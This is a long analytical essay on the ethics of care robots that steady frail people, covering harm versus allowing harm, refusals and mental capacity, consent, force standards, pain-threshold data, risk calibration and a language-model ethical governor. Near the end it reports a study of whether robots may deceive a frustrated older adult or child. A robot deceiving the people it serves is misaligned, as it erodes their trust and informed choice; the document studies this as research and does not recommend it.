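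Frances Kamm gives a reason to think that doing harm is at least slightly worse than allowing it. In her example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could divert it onto a track where it would kill five others. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, she would be permitted to divert the trolley, but clearly she is not. By the same reasoning, a robot should not hold a man if holding him would be exactly as dangerous as letting him stand.

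The distinction between causing and allowing harm matters much less when one person bears both risks and one risk is far smaller. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) imagine an unconscious man, Ali, whose cancer has a two-thirds chance of killing him. An operation would cure the cancer but has a one-third chance of killing him. They think it is clearly permissible for a surgeon to operate, although perhaps not if the operation were only slightly safer than the cancer. In version A of the chair case, holding the man prevents far more serious harm than it causes, so a designer who takes the distinction seriously could still let the robot hold him.

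### Does the distinction apply to a machine?

Samuel Scheffler argues that people who hold themselves to moral requirements must take special responsibility for what they do, rather than what they merely allow. This is a poor reason to build the distinction between doing and allowing into a robot, because a robot does not hold itself to moral requirements. Francis and Karhu add that today's machines are not moral agents, so only the human decisions to program and use them need justifying. A programmer who writes both the "hold" and "stand back" instructions helps cause the injuries that follow from either.

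Quinn's account fits machines better because it rests on the rights of the person harmed. He thinks the right not to be harmed is stronger than the right to be helped. A man presumably has the same right not to have his shoulder dislocated by a robot as by a nurse.

The designer also needs a way to tell harm the robot causes from harm it allows. HERA's test for causes does not separate them. The man would not have fallen if the robot had held him, so by that test the robot causes his fall by standing back. Another test compares what happened with what would have happened if the robot had been absent. The man would have fallen anyway, so by this test the robot allowed the fall, but it would have caused any bruise from its grip.

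This works in simple cases, but Frances Howard-Snyder gives a counterexample. An SS officer tortures someone to death, and a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home. The officer still killed the victim. Likewise, a robot that breaks a man's wrist does harm, even if a second robot would otherwise have gripped him just as hard.

Designers can measure how often the distinction between causing and allowing harm would change the robot's choice, but not whether the distinction matters morally. If tests showed that a padded grip almost never injured anyone, people who accept the distinction and people who reject it could agree on what the robot should do for nearly every unsteady man who wanted help.

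### Asimov's inaction clause

Asimov's first law puts both duties in one sentence without ranking them. If it covers risks as well as certain harms, it forbids both holding the man, which might injure him, and standing back, which might let him come to harm. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing robots that do no harm* that the law blurs the distinction between not harming (nonmaleficence) and helping (beneficence).

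Deleting the clause against allowing harm through inaction would leave only nonmaleficence, the duty not to cause harm. In one example, a surgeon could try to save a patient's limb with a risky operation, but nonmaleficence is a reason not to try. A care robot therefore also needs a duty to help, with limits on which harms it must prevent.

### Which harms the robot must prevent

Hutler and colleagues call these limits the robot's "sphere of responsibility", meaning the set of harms that its program must avoid or prevent. They do not mean that anyone should blame the robot. The sphere depends on the robot's task and abilities. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs has no duty to catch someone on the floor above, but it may have a duty to call an ambulance if it can perceive the accident.

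A robot takes on more responsibility when it starts a task. Hutler and colleagues say that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient causes the resulting infection and does not merely allow it. Similarly, a robot that takes a man's weight and then lets go has done more than fail to help him. A medicine trolley that rolls past while he sways has a weaker connection to his fall, and calling a nurse may be enough.

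Hutler and colleagues also defend a "Partnership Principle". People may give an autonomous robot a task only if they reasonably believe that it will not violate the obligations they would have if they did the task themselves. They use this principle to argue that medical robots must not cause harm, but it can also support a duty to help. If part of a night nurse's job is to steady residents, and a care home replaces her with a robot that never touches anyone, the home has taken away a protection that the residents had, and it can hardly defend itself by saying that the robot only allowed them to fall.

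A robot can take over a caregiver's duty to steady people without taking over all of her work. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, divide lifting a patient into two parts. They would let a robot move the patient safely, at a suitable angle, speed and force, but would leave it to a person to build the trust that later makes the patient honest about symptoms and willing to take medicine.

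To prevent the harms in its sphere, the robot first has to recognise them. One of Hutler's co-authors is developing a "harm ontology", a map of how objects can hurt people. It works roughly like this:

1. A vision system identifies the objects and people in a room.
2. The map links features of the objects to possible hazards.
3. It links those hazards to the vulnerabilities of each person present.

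Danger therefore depends on both the thing and the person. A loose rug might be harmless to a nurse but dangerous to a man who shuffles. The ontology will include injury, emotional harm and harm to dignity, so it could represent the humiliation of a man who is seized in front of his friends. It also has to account for the task, because a surgeon's incision is acceptable but a nicked artery is not.

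Engineers can test whether such a system spots the rug, but making the robot responsible for the rug is a decision about its job. Hutler and colleagues want nurses and other experienced staff to help with the design, and would leave some of the trade-offs to democratic institutions.

### Why a refusal can bind

Hutler and colleagues suggest that harms from a competent adult's own risky behaviour may fall outside the robot's sphere, because people need to make their own decisions and take responsibility for them. This helps explain why a refusal can bind the robot even when touching the person would be safer. Once the man in version B tells the robot to keep off, the robot would wrong him by gripping him, and it no longer has a duty to catch him.

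The earlier calculation of expected violations included only the first effect, which is why the margin was so small. If his refusal also cancels the duty to prevent the fall, standing back is better by a wide margin, and small errors in the weights no longer change the answer.

A refusal covers only what the person refuses. If a man tells a robot not to touch him as he stands up, he has not forbidden it to call a nurse or move a footstool out of his way. If he then falls and loses consciousness, the robot should not treat what he said as a refusal of an ambulance.

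The robot can also object before it obeys. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that when a machine refuses an order to protect the person who gave it, that person should be able to rebut the refusal. A care robot could warn the man that he looks unsteady, then keep its distance if he insists. His insistence is not enough if the order endangers somebody else, because he cannot accept a risk on that person's behalf.

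### When the person may not be able to decide

A man with dementia may be able to choose his lunch but not to judge whether the stairs are safe. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 therefore applies to one decision at a time. A person has capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Adults are presumed to have capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove that they lack it.

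If he cannot decide, carers may restrain him only when they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to him, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. The probabilities that his refusal had overridden therefore matter again. A 4 per cent chance of a serious fall might justify a steadying hand, but probably not strapping him into his chair.

MedEthEx recommends challenging some refusals that are not fully autonomous. Hutler and colleagues accept that this might be good advice for human staff, but they doubt that a robot should judge or challenge a patient's autonomy. A safer design would have clinicians assess the patient beforehand and record which decisions he can make.

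Between assessments, an infection or a new drug can make a competent person confused. A robot that obeys every refusal unless a clinician has recorded that the person lacks capacity will let some confused people fall, but one that overrides every refusal that sounds odd will hold some competent people against their will. The legal presumption of capacity favours obeying. Clinical trials could measure how often each default goes wrong, but someone would still have to decide how many falls are as bad as wrongly holding one person.

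### Agreeing to a risk

A robot's grip that would otherwise be wrong can be permissible if the person consents. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) list consent and informed consent as separate factors in whether a risk is acceptable, alongside its seriousness and probability. For a care robot, consent has at least three requirements.

- **Knowledge.** A resident should know how likely a single hold is to bruise or seriously injure her. She should also know the risk over a hundred holds, which sounds very different.
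- **Choice.** If the only alternative is to stay in bed until morning, her agreement means little. The home could offer her a human helper, even if she has to wait a few minutes.
- **The power to withdraw.** She must be able to change her mind while the robot is holding her. Letting go at once could drop her, so the robot should lower her to the chair or wait until she has her balance, and then release her.

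Researchers can test the first requirement by asking residents to explain the risk in their own words, and the third by having volunteers in harnesses tell the robot to let go.

### What people want the robot to do

Most of the surveys concern medicine, food and drink. Vanderelst and Willems (2020), in *Can We Agree on What Robots Should be Allowed to Do?*, asked 223 Americans about Annie, who refuses medicine that would prevent an illness. The illness varied from mild to severe but was never fatal. Respondents judged 12 ways a robot might respond.

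They broadly agreed that the robot may ask her again and must never physically restrain her, however severe the illness. For the three most severe illnesses, they also accepted that it could tell her doctor or someone she trusts. Overall, more than 75 per cent of them agreed on only about half of the combinations of action and illness.

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, ran four experiments with 2,150 people, who read about a doctor ordering a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants generally preferred a nurse who respected the refusal. In the first experiment, they rated a robot that used force about one point lower on a seven-point scale than a human who did the same, but rated the two equally when they respected the refusal. Results were similar in later experiments, whether the patient lived or died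 and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI.

The story also described the medicine as not absolutely necessary, so the results may not apply to a man who is about to break his hip. Risks to safety seem to change people's answers. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the groups consulted put a resident's autonomy above care when the resident refused to attend therapy. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". But when staff might be unable to find a resident, one participant put safety first.

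A request for something harmful is a different problem, because the robot can refuse without touching anyone. In Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), the Open Roboethics Initiative reports a poll with 325 responses. The poll asked about Emma, an alcoholic who tells her robot to fetch a drink, and Jack, a severely obese man who asks for junk food after a stroke. More than three-quarters of respondents said the robot should comply at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

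In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan and Michael Anderson discuss a patient who wants a robot to pour him a fourth glass of wine. If his doctor has told the robot to contact her when he drinks heavily, they think it should contact her and refuse to pour. This seems reasonable if he agreed to the arrangement, but if he didn't, it is less clear why the doctor's instruction should override his. One respondent to the poll suggested that patients and doctors program the robot together, which would settle the matter while the patient was sober.

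Surveys are good evidence of what residents would tolerate, and they can reveal that people rely on a factor, such as ownership, that many of them reject when asked about it. But surveys cannot show that a person's refusal is binding. Even if 80 per cent of the public approved of holding competent people down, the man in the chair would still have grounds for complaint. His own answer to a question over breakfast matters more in his case than the average answer from 2,000 strangers.

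### Pushing past one person to reach another

The man in the chair bears both the risk of being gripped and the risk of falling. Suppose instead that another man is falling and has a 50 per cent chance of serious injury, which the robot can cut to 10 per cent if it reaches him in time. A woman with a walking frame is in the way, and pushing past her creates a 2 per cent chance that she will fall and be injured just as seriously.

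Pushing past carries the lower total risk, preventing 0.38 serious injuries on average, but the woman gets nothing in return for her 2 per cent risk. Hansson holds that each person has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others' actions. He thinks this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving is the usual example. Other drivers endanger the woman, but she is also allowed to drive, and she benefits from cars and ambulances.

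The woman might benefit in the same way, because one day the robot may push past someone else to reach her. Each such rescue would cut her risk by 40 percentage points, and each time the robot pushes past her raises it by 2. She gains from the rule if the robot pushes past her fewer than 20 times for each time it rescues her this way. A steady resident who never needs rescuing is worse off under the rule, although the total number of injuries still falls. Even when everyone gains, the system may not be equitable if a few frail people bear most of the risk.

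Francis and Karhu argue for deciding such matters in advance. In their example, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle are unconscious with a disease that will kill two of them and spare the third, and each is equally likely to be spared. A drug would cure the two who would have died but kill the one who would have survived. The robot must give it to all three or to none. Once doctors know whom the disease will spare, giving the drug means killing that person to save the other two, and most people object. Before anyone knows, the drug cuts each patient's chance of death from two-thirds to one-third. Francis and Karhu conclude that people may program a robot beforehand to do something that would be wrong for a human to do at the time.

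The philosopher Johann Frick would reject this because he thinks each stage of a procedure must be justifiable to everyone at the time, even if a machine carries it out. Suppose an automatic process picks ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery and kills them in experiments that cure the other 90. Every child might prefer the gamble beforehand, but Frick thinks the process is wrong because the killing is unjustifiable when it happens.

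Francis and Karhu reply with a case in which a doctor presses a button that kills ten of the children at random, and researchers then study the bodies. Nobody picks out a living child and then kills her, yet this seems just as wrong, so Frick's principle does not explain why the first case is wrong. Francis and Karhu do not claim that a gamble in everyone's interest is always permissible, only that being in everyone's interest counts in its favour. They also mention other philosophers' example, closer to the care home, of a town that fits its ambulances with brakes that will not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths on board. This could be in everyone's interest beforehand, but it still seems wrong.

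Francis and Karhu's argument is strongest when nobody can interfere once the robot is running. A care robot needs a stop button, so a nurse who sees it heading for the woman has to decide again whether to let it run, this time knowing whom it may hurt. Francis and Karhu suggest that the nurse might be entitled to let it continue, just as people may honour the result of a fair lottery. That is easier to accept when the risk of injury is 2 per cent than when injury is nearly certain.

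To check whether the rule meets Hansson's condition, the home would need to log whom the robot pushes past as well as whom it catches. If most of the pushes involved one slow-moving woman seated by the dining-room door, the home would have to move her chair or change the rule.

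## Where the risk numbers come from and how far they can be trusted

Whichever method a real robot used, it would need real figures to replace the chair case's 10 per cent chance of a bruise and 0.2 per cent chance of a serious injury from the grip. Engineers know a lot about how hard a machine will press on a person, but much less about how that force would affect a frail 85-year-old.

### From a hazard to a number

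In machine safety, a hazard is anything that could cause harm. An engineer lists the hazards for a particular robot, task and group of people, then estimates how severe each harm could be and how likely it is. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) do this in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* for a soft-armed robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The hazards include blunt and sharp contact, pinching by the gripper, spills and falls. A robot that steadies people would need extra entries, such as pulling on a weak shoulder or letting go too early.

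Engineers often sort harms into broad classes of severity. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related controls from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), separates slight injuries, which normally heal, from serious ones, which normally cause lasting damage or death. Such classes rank harms, but they give no basis for deciding whether a broken hip is 20 times as bad as a bruise, as the chair table assumes, or 200 times as bad.

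Many of the probabilities in safety standards measure how often the machine fails, not how likely it is to hurt someone. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default for a robot's protective stop is "performance level d". A stop at that level fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. That figure doesn't cover injuries a robot could cause while all its parts are working properly, such as a dislocated shoulder.

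To predict the force on a person, engineers use a contact model. The simplest one treats the person's flesh as a spring that absorbs all the robot's energy of motion:

F = v√(mk)

*v* is the robot's speed at contact, *m* is the moving mass behind the contact and *k* is the stiffness of the flesh. If a 4-kilogram robot arm moves at 0.25 metres per second into flesh with a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag. If the flesh is twice as stiff, because there is less of it over the bone, the force rises to 141 newtons.

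Pagliarani and colleagues' full model adds the robot's shape, its motors, its controller and the way pressure spreads over the skin. They compare the resulting force with the maximum allowed for that person and situation:

safety margin = 1 − F / F_max

A grip of 80 newtons under a limit of 100 has a margin of 0.2, and a negative margin means the robot has exceeded the limit.

### Which standards apply to a care robot?

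The best-known force limits come from factories. In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. As IBF Solutions explains, part 2 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work beside people. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow ISO 10218 have been presumed to meet the safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive that the standard covers.

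The standard sets separate limits for force and pressure. It also distinguishes a brief knock from clamping, where the person can't pull away. A robot's grip on someone's arm is closer to clamping.

However, part 2 doesn't cover healthcare, lifting people or service robots that the public can reach (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is a closer fit. As of June 2026, its 2014 edition was still in force and a second edition was awaiting final approval. The second edition doesn't cover medical robots either, so a robot that lifts patients or gives out medicine could fall outside both standards.

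ISO's (2024) draft of the second edition includes sections on physical contact and autonomous decisions. According to a footnote to some of the standards the draft relies on, designers should consider whether the figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children".

### One limit and the people behind it

Researchers usually base contact limits on pain. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons. There are no accurate data on the forces that cause mild injuries, partly because it would be unethical to injure volunteers. Pain also normally starts at a lower force than injury, so a robot that doesn't cause pain shouldn't injure anyone.

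DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes a study financed by Germany's statutory accident insurance. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 until it began to hurt. At the tip of the index finger, the median threshold was 58 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 newtons or less, and another tenth felt none until the force reached 102 newtons or more.

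In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) report further tests, run because most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional. They also explain that when the contact area is small, the maximum force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area, and that a fixed force limit applies once the area is large enough.

These tests led to a proposed limit of 100 newtons for a blunt surface that slowly squeezes the forearm muscle. The limit is based on data from 40 volunteers, whom physicians had checked for existing health problems. It is the estimated 75th percentile of pain thresholds in a workforce that is 70 per cent male, so three-quarters of those workers would feel at least slight pain at that force. That may be acceptable for a rare factory accident, but it is a poor target for a robot that takes hold of the same man ten times a day.

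The volunteers also differ from the people a care robot would hold. DGUV warns that its results can't readily be applied to sick people. Park and colleagues tested only men aged 20 to 50 and excluded anyone with a pacemaker or an artificial metal joint. The physicians who advised Behrens and Pliske ruled out tests on the neck muscle because the risk of injury was too high.

Pain may be an unreliable measure of risk for frail people. A force that hardly hurts a metalworker might fracture a woman's brittle bones. A man with nerve damage might feel nothing before his skin tears, and one with severe dementia might be unable to tell anyone he is in pain.

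Even good data can give very different risk figures, depending on whether the risk is counted per measurement or per person. The 12,047 measurements in the DGUV study produced 16 small bruises, a rate of 0.13 per cent. But those bruises occurred in 10 of the 100 volunteers, so the risk per person over the whole study was 10 per cent. An engineer who used the 10 per cent figure for a single grip would overstate the risk by a factor of about 75, and one who used the 0.13 per cent figure for a month of grips would understate it.

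### Hazards to dignity

None of this covers the harm of being handled like a parcel. The British Standards Institution (BSI) deals with such harms in BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Stahl (2018), in *Pflegeroboter*, a book on care robots, describes the 2016 edition, which extends the vocabulary of machine safety:

- Ethical harm is anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. Examples include embarrassment, humiliation and being disregarded.
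- An ethical hazard is a source of such harm.
- Ethical risk is the probability of such harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

The 2016 edition has a table that lists hazards, the risks each one creates, a way to reduce those risks and a way to check that the remedy works. For the chair case, a designer might enter "holds a resident without asking" as the hazard and "humiliation in front of other residents" as the risk. The remedy could be to ask first, and the check could be interviews with residents. Stahl notes that designers should review the hazards with the people they may affect, and that the guide covers human dignity and informed consent. The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), also covers physical, psychological and social hazards.

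This is useful because it makes designers look for harms that a force sensor can't detect. It works less well for duties. If the robot holds a man against his will and he doesn't feel humiliated, the ethical risk may be low, but the robot has still overridden his refusal. A designer who believes that robots have a duty to respect refusals should record the unwanted hold itself as a breach, whether or not it upsets the man.

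The 2016 edition also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a robot should be no riskier than a human doing the same job. This avoids choosing an absolute limit, but it requires knowing, for example, how often nurses injure people while steadying them. It also sets a low standard for respecting residents' autonomy in a care home where staff routinely ignore what they say.

### How many safe holds are enough?

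Suppose testers want to show that a hold causes serious injury less than 0.2 per cent of the time. As with the 300 clean holds that supported a 1 per cent limit, a robot exactly at the limit should have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record over *n* independent holds:

0.998ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 1,497

The usual shortcut is the rule of three. If there are no injuries in *n* trials, the injury rate is below 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate of serious injury is below 1 in 500 therefore requires 1,500 holds with no serious injuries, or about 2,370 if one person is seriously injured during the test.

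A fairly safe robot can easily fail this test. One with a true injury rate of 0.001 per hold, half the permitted rate, would have a 78 per cent chance of injuring somebody within 1,500 holds. Testing stricter limits takes far more data. To keep the risk over a day's 500 holds within 1 per cent, the risk per hold must be no more than about 0.00002, and testing that would take 150,000 holds.

A care home with 50 residents and 500 holds a day could record 1,500 holds in three days. But if the true rate of serious injury were 0.002 per hold, those holds would cause three serious injuries on average. Testers would therefore want to start with dummies and healthy volunteers, and then guess how much worse the results would be for frail people.

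Repeated holds on the same residents also provide less evidence than the formula assumes. If 2 per cent of old people have a condition that makes the grip dangerous, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the home's 50 residents has it. The robot could then hold those residents safely thousands of times and still break the arm of a new resident who has the condition.

### When the robot misreads the situation

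A robot also has to perceive the facts its duties depend on. Suppose residents refuse help at 5 per cent of those 500 daily rises, and the robot's speech recogniser misses one refusal in 20. The robot will then hold somebody against their will more than once a day on average. If the recogniser also mistakes other remarks for refusals at 2 per cent of the remaining rises, the robot will fail to help nine or ten times a day when nobody has refused.

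A contact limit can't catch either error, because an unwanted grip can be gentle. Better moral reasoning doesn't help much either if the robot has the wrong facts, as Waldner and colleagues' simulated arm often did.

The same problem affects the choice of force limit. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend conservative limits when a robot can't tell which group a person belongs to or how vulnerable they are. Otherwise, a robot that mistakes a frail patient for a visitor would use too high a limit and overestimate the safety margin.

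### A language model as ethical governor

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) proposes a much quicker method, in which a governor computes a risk score from a written description of a robot arm's task. If the score is below a threshold, the arm performs the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe pose.

The score comes from DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained it on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of actions that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. From the model's probability that the task is unsafe, the governor calculates

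score = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label, and variance measures how far apart the two labels' probabilities are.

The researchers trained the model on four fifths of the labelled descriptions and tested it on the rest. The results cover 2,782 descriptions, which matches the size of the test set, so they appear to describe the model's performance on everyday situations rather than robot tasks.

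| Label | Model judged it acceptable | Model judged it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

The model classified 73 per cent of actions correctly. Labelling every action acceptable would have been correct 54 per cent of the time, so the model had learned something. But it approved 33 per cent of the unacceptable actions and rejected 22 per cent of the acceptable ones. A conservative safety filter should wrongly approve fewer actions than it wrongly rejects, and this model did the opposite, although Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut say its behaviour is consistent with such a filter. They also acknowledge that it overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely to classify new ones well.

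They also scored descriptions of simulated robot-arm tasks with different hazards and distances from people. The scores clustered around 0.10–0.15 and 0.65–0.70, and were consistently high for tasks that could hurt someone. They did not test a physical arm, and they report no error rate for these tasks or count of injuries avoided.

### Is the score a probability of harm?

The risk score can't be read as the probability that a task is unsafe. Assuming the usual sample formula for variance, which fits the reported scores, the score is 0.1 when the model is certain that a task is safe and 0.7 when it is certain that the task is unsafe. If an engineer set the threshold at 0.8, hoping to allow only a few risky tasks, the system would never stop the arm.

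The allowance for uncertainty hardly works either. The uncertainty term is highest when the model gives the labels similar probabilities, but the variance term is highest when one label gets nearly all the probability. As one term rises the other falls, and together they always add between 0.075 and 0.1. The score is therefore little more than a rescaled version of the model's initial estimate.

That guess is about whether people would label a description unacceptable, not whether a grip will injure someone. "Hold the man's arm as he stands up" gets the same score whether the robot grips with 20 newtons of force or 200. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut present the governor as an addition to physical safety controls and plan to add vision and distance sensors.

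A language model could still help in the chair case, because it might detect the moral difference between "hold the man" and "hold the man, who has asked not to be touched". Version B depends on that request, which no contact model includes. But moving to the "safe" pose could drop a man whom the robot is already supporting.

### Checking forecasts against what happens

A robot's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen. When it predicts a 4 per cent chance of a fall, people should fall about 4 per cent of the time. To check this, testers group similar predictions and count the falls. If the robot makes that prediction 1,000 times without stepping in and there are 80 falls, it is underestimating the risk by half, and the testers can correct its forecasts.

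The governor's results suggest poor calibration, at least late in training. Its average error on new descriptions rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes. A model that always gave a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69. Since the governor was usually right, an error this high means it must have been extremely confident in many of its mistakes.

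Risk estimates can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for individuals. Suppose 900 steady residents each have a 2 per cent chance of falling and 100 frail residents each have a 22 per cent chance. A robot that predicts 4 per cent for everyone is calibrated overall, but its estimate is wrong for every resident. If it steps in only when the predicted risk is above 5 per cent, it won't help the people most likely to fall. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for frail residents.

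Falls and bruises are common enough for such checks, but serious grip injuries are too rare. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, 1,500 holds produce three injuries on average, and any number from one to six would be unsurprising. Forces are much easier to check, because the robot can compare its prediction with a measurement every time it touches someone. This is a good reason to calibrate the safety margin, as Pagliarani and colleagues do. The weak point is then the force limit itself, which is still based on data from healthy volunteers.

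### Acting on a range

A robot can use a range instead of a single number when its numbers are known to be rough. Pagliarani and colleagues propose that it calculate a cautious lower bound for each action's margin, chosen so that the real margin falls below the bound in at most a fraction α of test trials. The robot acts only if the bound is above zero, and otherwise uses a fallback its designers have defined.

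Suppose the robot expects to press with 80 newtons, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the force will exceed 110. With a limit of 100 newtons and α at 5 per cent, the expected margin is 0.2 but the cautious bound is −0.1, so the robot must grip more gently or use its fallback. Choosing α also sets a kind of risk limit, because at 5 per cent a robot that holds people 500 times a day could exceed the force limit 25 times.

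The robot can treat the chance of serious harm the same way. The ranges below are invented, except that 300 holds without a serious injury would support the 1 per cent upper figure for the grip in the first row. Each range for holding also includes the 0.5 per cent chance that the man falls anyway.

| What the robot knows about the man | Stand back | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the people in the trials | 2–8% | 0.5–1.5% |
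| May have brittle bones | 2–8% | 0.5–5.5% |

In the first row, holding is safer even if all the robot's estimates are wrong in the direction least favourable to holding. The robot can make this choice without 1,500 trials, although a regulator who wants proof of a rate below 0.2 per cent needs that many. In the second row, the ranges overlap, so better information could change the choice.

A robot can also choose badly if it uses a pessimistic risk estimate for only one action. Designers test grips carefully and may have a pessimistic figure for them, but only a best guess for falls. In the second row, a robot that compared the pessimistic 5.5 per cent for holding the man with the best guess of 4 per cent for standing back would let him stand alone. If it used the pessimistic figure for both, it would compare 5.5 per cent with 8 per cent and hold him.

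Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots that only avoid contact may withdraw so often that they are useless. They want tests of whether a robot drops its extra caution once it is less uncertain. They also mention gathering information before doing anything irreversible. Beside the chair, the robot could ask the man whether he wants help, or check whether a clinician has recorded brittle bones. If he is already falling, it has no time for either, so its designers need to have estimated the risk of the fallback as carefully as the risk of the grip.

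## How these systems have been tested against ethical theories

A robot with accurate risk estimates can still choose badly. Researchers have tested how well machines choose by comparing the machines' answers with those of ethicists, surveying the public, proving properties of the programs and, more recently, asking large AI models to judge long lists of everyday hazards.

### The Ethical Turing Test

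Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with a modified version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. They compare the program's answers with an ethicist's answers to the same questions, rather than having a judge guess which is which. The program passes if "a significant number" of the answers match.

The test had 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112 (85 per cent).

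GenEth had learned from 17 of the 28 dilemmas. It adjusts a principle until it fits all its training cases, so a match on one of these shows that an outside ethicist agrees with whoever supplied the case, but is no evidence that the program can handle a new one. If all 17 mismatched answers were on the 11 new dilemmas, the outside ethicists agreed with the program on only 27 of their 44 answers there, or 61 per cent.

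It is fairer to compare the program's score with how often the ethicists agreed with each other. They were unanimous on 17 dilemmas, and a majority agreed with the program on the other 11. If each question had two possible answers, five of those 11 dilemmas had one dissenter and six had two. Two outside ethicists would then have given the same answer about 77 per cent of the time, so the program matched them more often than they matched each other. This result is respectable, although any program that always gives the majority's answer will do at least this well.

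The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Anderson and Anderson are not very worried by this, because they think machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area. But a robot that holds people has to deal with refusals all the time.

They also expect the score to improve if the questions are reworded to bring out the ethical features. It probably would, partly because the ethicists could then see which features the program counts. Even a perfect score would not show that the answers were right. If Hooker and Kim are correct that notifying an overseer does not violate a patient's autonomy, a program that repeated the ethicists' mistake would score higher than one that avoided it.

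### One dilemma, several theories

A designer who doesn't know which theory is right can run several on the same case. Lindner and colleagues did this with HERA on three dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one other person. In the second, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people on board unless the crew throws the heaviest overboard. The third is the eldercare robot's lie to Mr Smith about the junkyard.

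| Principle | Divert the trolley | Throw the man overboard | Lie to Mr Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Required | Required | Required |
| Double effect | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Optional | Required | Optional |

The Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Diverting the trolley is worse for the one person on the side track, so the bystander may divert it or not. On the boat, the heaviest man dies either way, so throwing him overboard is worse for nobody.

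Double effect permits the crew to throw him overboard, although his death looks like a textbook case of harm as a means. He would have drowned anyway, so under HERA's test for causes, throwing him into the sea does not cause his death. The same problem could arise with a care robot. If a man were certain to break his hip in a fall, and a robot broke the same hip while gripping him, the test would not count the robot as the cause of the injury.

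Lindner and colleagues give good reasons for using several principles. More people may accept an action that satisfies all of them, and when the principles conflict, the robot can pause and ask someone. They cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflicted in exactly the cases that people found morally difficult. A robot could therefore call a nurse when these principles conflict, if it has time.

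Such a comparison can't show which theory is best, and its results depend heavily on the model. Suppose the designer models the chair case so that the man falls if the robot stands back and gets a bruise if it holds him. The utilitarian principle then requires the robot to hold him, and the Pareto principle allows either action. His real chance of a serious fall would not affect either result, because HERA's ordinary models contain no probabilities.

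### Asking people to apply the theories

In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge whether deception is acceptable when someone is frustrated. In one scenario, an older adult is learning to sort pills, and deception might keep them practicing. In the other, a child is playing Connect Four, and the opponent could lose on purpose or let the child cheat.

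A hundred members of the public gave their own opinions. Of the 30 ethics experts invited, 22 replied, and they answered on behalf of five theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. Experts could answer "uncertain", which they did 22 per cent of the time for the pills and 38 per cent for the game. Chen and colleagues left those answers out.

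The researchers compared the scenarios with McNemar's test, which ignores people who gave the same answer to both and checks whether the rest lean one way more than chance would explain. When the adult and the child had each made one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care, where deceiving the child was more acceptable. When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, deceiving the adult was significantly less acceptable to the public and under every theory except social justice.

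Too few experts took part for the first result to show that the theories disagree about small mistakes. The ethics of care had a p-value of 0.03125, which the exact test gives when six experts answer the two scenarios differently and all six differ in the same direction. Kantian ethics had a p-value of 0.0625, which the test gives for five such experts, so the apparent difference between the two theories is a difference of one expert.

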